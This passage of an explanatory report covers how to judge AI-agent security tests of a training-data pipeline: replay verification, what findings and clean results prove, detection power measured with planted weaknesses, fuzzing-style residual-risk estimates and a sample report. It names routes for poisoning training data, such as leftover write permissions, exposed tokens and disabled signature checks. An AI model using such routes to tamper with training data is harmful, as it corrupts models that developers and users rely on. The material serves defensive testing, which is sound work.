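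Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual reported values more often. When the deviation was a wrong learning rate, this cut the median audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the setting. When the trainer had skipped updates, which left nothing unusual in the reports, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. Adding a few well-written records to a batch would probably resemble the second case, although the study didn't test that.

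Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but recording a run for exact replay made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as hard to deploy in training systems built for speed, and accepts small numerical differences instead. *SciCheck* (2026) also accepts them. To save storage, it chooses segments at random after the trainer has committed to the results, then lets the trainer delete the rest. Cryptographic proofs could avoid replay and keep the data private, but according to *OVIG* they remain too demanding for routine training of large models.

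Most of these methods require the trainer to show its data and model to someone else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. The router company doesn't have this problem if it trains its own model. It can use a separate service, which the training job's account cannot alter, to record the digest of each batch as the data leaves storage. That would not catch a training image that adds records afterwards, so the company still has to control who can change the image.

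Like a signature, this kind of proof does not show that the original records were sound. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that was already in the dataset when the customer committed to it. Once someone has found the tampered record, the company can use the proof to look up which training jobs read that record and which models need replacing.

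## What findings and clean results support

A test of the router company's pipeline might reveal a leftover permission, a test file in the clean folder or a marked record in a batch log. These findings support different conclusions, and describing all three as "training data at risk" would obscure the differences.

### From a weakness to a changed model

The table orders the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest.

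| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | A separate program reproduces the fault | Whether anyone can use it to change training data |
| An identity can write | That identity makes a harmless change under the rules that apply to real records, and a separate program confirms it | Whether the filter keeps the record |
| The pipeline accepts a record | The marked record appears in the filter's output | Whether the release job selects it for a dataset version |
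| A training job loads a record | The record's digest appears in the batch log of a job with the real code, account and settings | Whether the model learns anything from it |
| The model's behaviour changes | Models trained with the record behave differently from models trained without it | Who put the record there |

The fourth row is the first in which the reachability claim is true. A marked record in a batch also proves the claims in the rows above, but only for the route that record took.

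The last row is outside the scope of infrastructure testing. It requires several training runs with the record and several without it, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Even a clear difference would not prove tampering, as a hostile customer's permitted post could have the same effect.

A key found in a notebook supports the claim in the first row but does not show that attackers can poison the model, which is the claim in the last row.

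### What a validated finding proves

If the agent gets a marked record into a batch in only one run out of thirty, that still proves a path exists, though the path may be harder to find than if every run had succeeded.

A finding proves only what the agent could do from one starting position, in one configuration, on one date. Suppose the agent started with a contractor's account on 5 October, when the annotation tool's service account could still write to the clean folder. The finding doesn't show that someone with only a forum account could do the same, or that the path still works after the company changes that permission.

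Finding a way to alter training data doesn't show that anyone used it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separate sentences for access, modification and publication, and labels claims as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation), unknown or corrected. For the router company, it is confirmed that a contractor's account could write to the clean folder on 5 October, but unknown whether a contractor had already done so.

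### Thirty failed attempts

A finding proves that an attack path exists, but a clean result is weaker evidence because no number of failed attempts can rule one out. The company must first check that the test took place. In one of their scans, Noumi and colleagues found that an agent could finish normally without writing its output file, which made the next stage skip an entire class of vulnerability. Their harness now uses ordinary code to detect the missing file and record a diagnostic. The model's provider may also tighten its safety filter, so that the model refuses work it did the week before. Noumi and colleagues advise running a fixed set of practice tasks before each test, so that nobody mistakes these refusals for evidence that the target is more secure.

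Suppose 30 runs finish properly and all of them fail. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds with probability s in each, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − s)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on s after n failures:

s ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, the bound is about 9.5%. A quick approximation, 3/n, gives 10%. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients.

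The 9.5% is a bound on how often this agent succeeds against this pipeline, not on the probability that a path exists. The agent's success rate would be zero if the pipeline had no path or if the only path ran through a web page that the agent can't operate. The thirty failures don't show which is the case, and more failures wouldn't either.

### The probability that a path exists

To estimate that probability, the company needs two other numbers. One is p, the probability it gave to a path before the test. The other is d, the test's detection power, which is the probability that the test reports a path if there is one. Bayes' theorem then gives:

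P(path | clean result) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a pipeline has a path, p, is 50%, and the probability that the test finds an existing path, d, is 70%. Of 200 pipelines, 100 have a path. The test finds 70 of these paths and returns clean results for the other 30 pipelines and for the 100 without a path. So 30 of the 130 clean results are wrong, and a clean result lowers the probability of a path from 50% to about 23%. This calculation assumes that validation removes every false finding.

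The chance that a path exists after a clean result depends heavily on the starting probability, p. The same clean result leaves a 73% chance of a path if p is 90%, and a 3% chance if p is 10%. A company that has never reviewed its permissions has good reason to choose a high p.

Repeating the test lowers the chance of missing a path only if the agent is able to see that path. If each repetition had an independent 70% chance of finding any path, three repetitions would bring the chance of missing it below 3%. But suppose the agent can never see 20% of paths, perhaps because it lacks a tool for one cloud service. To have 70% power overall, it must find 87.5% of the paths it can see, and repeating the test will still miss the 20% it can't.

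| Clean tests in a row | Probability of a path if misses are independent | Probability if the agent never sees 20% of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 16.7% |

With the blind spot, unlimited repetition lowers the probability only to about 17%, because 20 of the original 100 paths stay hidden. Nearly all the benefit of repetition comes from the second run. If the company instead adds a human tester who finds half of the paths the agent always misses, the lowest achievable probability falls to about 9%.

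### Different testers miss different things, up to a point

Tests of agents that look for flaws in source code suggest that such blind spots exist. *HoF-Bench* (2026) ran ten models four times each on 95 published vulnerabilities. Together, the forty runs found 84. No model found the other 11, even though AI systems had originally discovered the vulnerabilities in the benchmark.

Using different models helps only slightly. In the same benchmark, one pass from each of the four leading models found an expected 68 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model. The stronger reason to mix models was cost. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the four passes of the best model cost $128.

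*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) shows that agents often miss the same vulnerabilities. The leading agents each found about three in four of the target vulnerabilities. If their misses were independent, three of them together would miss less than 2%, but the top three together missed about a tenth. All eight agents combined still missed 23 targets.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A company that buys the two best testing agents may therefore gain less from the second than their separate scores suggest.

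A different kind of tool may add more. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), model agents found a hard-coded database password in one project in all 25 runs, but across the benchmark they were weaker on missing resource limits and insecure connections, which a fixed scanner checks for systematically. Snyk sells the scanner and used its results as the reference set, so the scanner automatically scored 100%. The comparison therefore can't show which is better overall, though it is plausible that they miss different things. People also add coverage, as they did in the study by Lin and colleagues with a graphical page that ARTEMIS couldn't handle.

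Most of this evidence comes from source code, which an agent can read in full, so the percentages may not apply to a machine-learning pipeline.

### Planting known weaknesses

The 70% detection power in the Bayesian example was invented. To measure the actual figure, someone who doesn't operate the agent plants known weaknesses in a pipeline, and the harness counts how many of them the agent turns into validated findings.

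The US defence research agency DARPA used planted vulnerabilities on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that experts wrote them by hand and put them into real open-source software. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that seven fully autonomous systems worked on 53 such projects for about 143 hours in the August 2025 final. Real software may also contain vulnerabilities that nobody planted, so a tester has to count those separately.

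The router company could plant its weaknesses in a copy of the pipeline, since anyone could exploit a weakness planted in the live one. It might give the rerun role to the wrong group, leave a token in a notebook, or switch one training job's signature check to warning-only mode. A person should first confirm that each weakness can be exploited, because another rule may block it. The agent then gets the same starting position, time and number of runs as in the real test.

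If the agent finds 14 of 20 planted weaknesses, its estimated detection power is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. In the Bayesian example, a clean result would then leave a 13% to 34% probability that a weakness is present. Narrowing the interval to about ten points on either side would take about 80 planted weaknesses.

An overall detection rate can also be misleading if the agent finds some kinds of fault more reliably than others. If it found all ten planted permission faults but only four of ten planted faults in signature checks, its estimated detection rate for paths that depend on a missing signature check is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%.

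A detection rate estimated from planted weaknesses is valid only for similar weaknesses. People plant weaknesses they already know about, which are probably also the ones an agent recognises most easily, so the estimate may be too high for unfamiliar ones. It will also be too high for paths that combine several weaknesses if the company plants only single ones. An agent that finds each weakness 70% of the time finds both weaknesses in a two-step path 49% of the time, if the two detections are independent. A company that wants to measure how often the agent finds whole paths should plant whole paths.

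Planting weaknesses close together can make the measured detection rate too low. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 62% in files that contained three. Newer models may be more persistent, but it is still sensible to spread planted weaknesses across the pipeline.

### Estimating what the agent has not tried

Software testers have worked on a similar problem in fuzzing, which means automatically generating huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes a program fail. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) asked what a researcher has learned after a week of fuzzing without finding a vulnerability, and he drew on ecology for his answer. If an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that the ecologist hasn't seen.

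In Böhme's version, each test input is a caught insect and each behaviour of the program is a species. The Good-Turing estimator predicts how many new species the next sample will contain:

U = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of species that appeared in exactly one sample. If a sample can contain only one species, U is the probability that the next sample contains a new species.

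The same arithmetic works for whole runs of an agent. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran an identical agent-based code scan ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible bugs. Together, the runs reported 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. U is therefore 55/10, so an eleventh run would probably add five or six. The second run added about 32 and the third 18. These reports are unconfirmed, and the number of real vulnerabilities may not rise in proportion to the number of reports.

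A clean result has no findings to count, so the company has to count what the agent tried, such as each combination of identity, action and location. If a run can discover a new weakness only by trying something new, the chance of trying something new is an upper bound on the chance of discovering a new weakness. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) applies this reasoning to parts of a program's code.

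Lee and Böhme also correct a flaw in the older estimator. In their example, the hundredth execution of a program enters a rarely used branch and runs over a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, and U rises to 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. They instead count the executions that contain at least one such piece. Three of the 100 executions do, which gives an estimate of 3%. Similarly, if 6 of the router company's 30 runs tried something that no other run tried, the next run has about a 20% chance of trying something new.

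All these estimates assume that every sample comes from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they use earlier inputs to choose the next ones. In his first study, Böhme found that the estimators still performed reasonably well on a popular fuzzer of this kind. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that estimators built for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk, because an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given error as it goes on. An engineer who trusts the estimate might stop when reaching the target risk level would still take orders of magnitude more testing. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether this bias fades late in a campaign,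 and presents experiments designed to find out.

A testing agent adapts far more than a fuzzer does. One line on a settings page can change its entire plan, so the steps within a run are far from independent samples. The company can reduce this problem by treating each whole run as one sample and starting every run without notes from the previous one. However, the agent may well test less effectively this way, because it can't learn from failures in earlier runs.

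Even with independent runs, the estimates cover only what this agent could eventually discover, because the counts don't include paths it never tries. A low chance of trying something new suggests that more runs of the same agent would add little. Planted weaknesses give some idea of what the agent has overlooked.

### When results expire

OWASP's *Reporting*, a guide for security testers, includes a sample disclaimer that describes a test as a "point in time" assessment. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* guidance requires a new test at least once a year and after any significant architectural change. The New South Wales government's *Test and verify security* adds that a system can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability, even if the owner has not changed the system.

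Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code also became several times more common. An old storage library with few reported vulnerabilities is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

If each week brings a probability c that some change opens a path, the probability of a path after t weeks is

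P(t) = 1 − (1 − P₀)(1 − c)^t

where P₀ is the probability just after the test. With P₀ at 23% and c at an invented 1%, the probability reaches 41% after half a year. After 43 weeks it is back at 50%, where it stood before the test. The formula ignores changes that happen to close a path, so it is somewhat pessimistic, but it suggests that a yearly test is too rare for a pipeline that changes every week.

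It makes more sense to repeat the affected part of a test when something relevant changes, such as a role, a container image, the annotation tool's version or a supplier. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated such a policy for fuzzing, using 15,210 days of changes to 15 software projects. A simple statistical model estimated which days' changes were risky, and extra testing on those days found vulnerabilities more efficiently than testing under rules that ignored the predictions.

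Validated findings expire too, but the company can cheaply replay each one after a change.

### Better-resourced attackers and earlier ones

The bound from failed attempts applies to an attacker who searches the way the agent does and makes about as many attempts. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 3%. It will fail 30 times in a row about 40% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 such attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

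*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate species estimates to a longer campaign, which partly accounts for an attacker with more time but not for one who works differently. A real attacker may have a newer model, an accomplice inside the company or a credential that the tester never received, and won't respect the test's agreed scope. The company can narrow this gap by giving the agent advantages such as the source code, a map of the pipeline and a more powerful account.

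No test of the current pipeline can show whether someone tampered with it earlier. If the company removed the annotation tool's leftover permission in October, a test in November will show that the path is closed, but a contractor may have used it in September. To find out, the company has to establish when the permission appeared and search the storage logs for writes under that account since then. It also has to compare the files with digests recorded before the permission appeared and stored where the account had no access. If the permission is two years old and the logs go back 90 days, old digests are the only evidence for most of the period, and without them the company can't tell whether tampering occurred then. Hugging Face's statement that it found no evidence of tampering likewise depended on what its records could show.

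### Decisions that the results can improve

Agent testing can be useful even though a finding doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data and a clean result doesn't prove that tampering is impossible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, compares penetration tests to a financial audit, which checks that an organisation's own daily controls work. It says that penetration tests should not be the main way to look for vulnerabilities. On this view, an agent that finds one leftover permission has also shown that the company's permission reviews miss such things.

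The company can use findings to decide on repairs without estimating any probabilities. The findings show which permission to remove and which removal would block the most paths, and a rerun shows whether the repair worked.

A clean result is useful when it lowers the probability of a path enough to change a decision. Suppose the company could rebuild its dataset from trusted sources before the next training job, which would cost $30,000 and remove any tampered samples. If a path exists and the company doesn't rebuild, its expected loss is $100,000, allowing for the chance that nobody uses the path. Rebuilding is worthwhile if the probability of a path is above 30%, so a clean result that lowers it from 50% to 23% changes the decision from rebuilding to not rebuilding. The decision is close, though, because uncertainty about detection power means the probability after a clean result could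 be anywhere from 13% to 34%.

If the expected loss were $1 million, the threshold would be 3%, and the clean result would not change the decision. The company should then rebuild regardless of what the agent finds, and it can work this out before paying for the test.

The measurements also help the company plan its next test. If the agent missed most of the planted signature faults, the company should have a person or another tool examine the signature checks instead of paying for another run.

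### A model report statement

Readers can make these judgements only if the report contains the necessary information. OWASP's template asks for the scope, limitations and timeline. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on AI-discovered vulnerabilities separate raw reports from validated ones and give the number of runs and the cost of failed ones. For a reachability claim, the report also needs the starting position and the detection power. It should also state the stage at which the agent's attempts ended, because an agent that never writes a record has not tested the later stages.

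For a retest at the router company after it removed the leftover permission, the statement might read as follows:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, a testing agent tried to get a tampered sample into the training job for the support assistant. The test covered the annotation tool, the storage bucket, the registry and the training job's loading code. The agent started outside the company's network with an ordinary contractor's account, a map of the pipeline and no other secrets. Of 32 runs, which cost $9,600 in total, 30 finished and two reached the time limit while testing label exports. The agent reported 11 possible weaknesses, but a separate program failed to reproduce nine of them and could not evaluate the other two, which the appendix describes. No run produced a validated finding. If the 30 completed runs were independent, the upper bound on this agent's success rate per run is 9.5%,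 with 95% confidence. No run achieved an unauthorised write, so the agent did not test acceptance, selection or loading. In a separate test, staff placed a marked record in the raw folder. The filter accepted it, the release job selected it and a practice job loaded it, so the company should not rely on these stages to stop a similar record. On a copy of the pipeline, the same agent found 14 of 20 planted weaknesses in the same number of runs (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%). These were excess permissions, exposed tokens and missing signature checks, and the figure does not apply to other kinds of weakness. The test excluded false labels from contractors acting within their permissions, other routes that the company authorises, deception of staff, suppliers' systems, the filter's accuracy and the model's behaviour. It provides no evidence about tampering before 2 November. The result expires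 when the company changes any permission or software in scope, when someone publishes a relevant vulnerability, or on 20 February 2027, whichever comes first.
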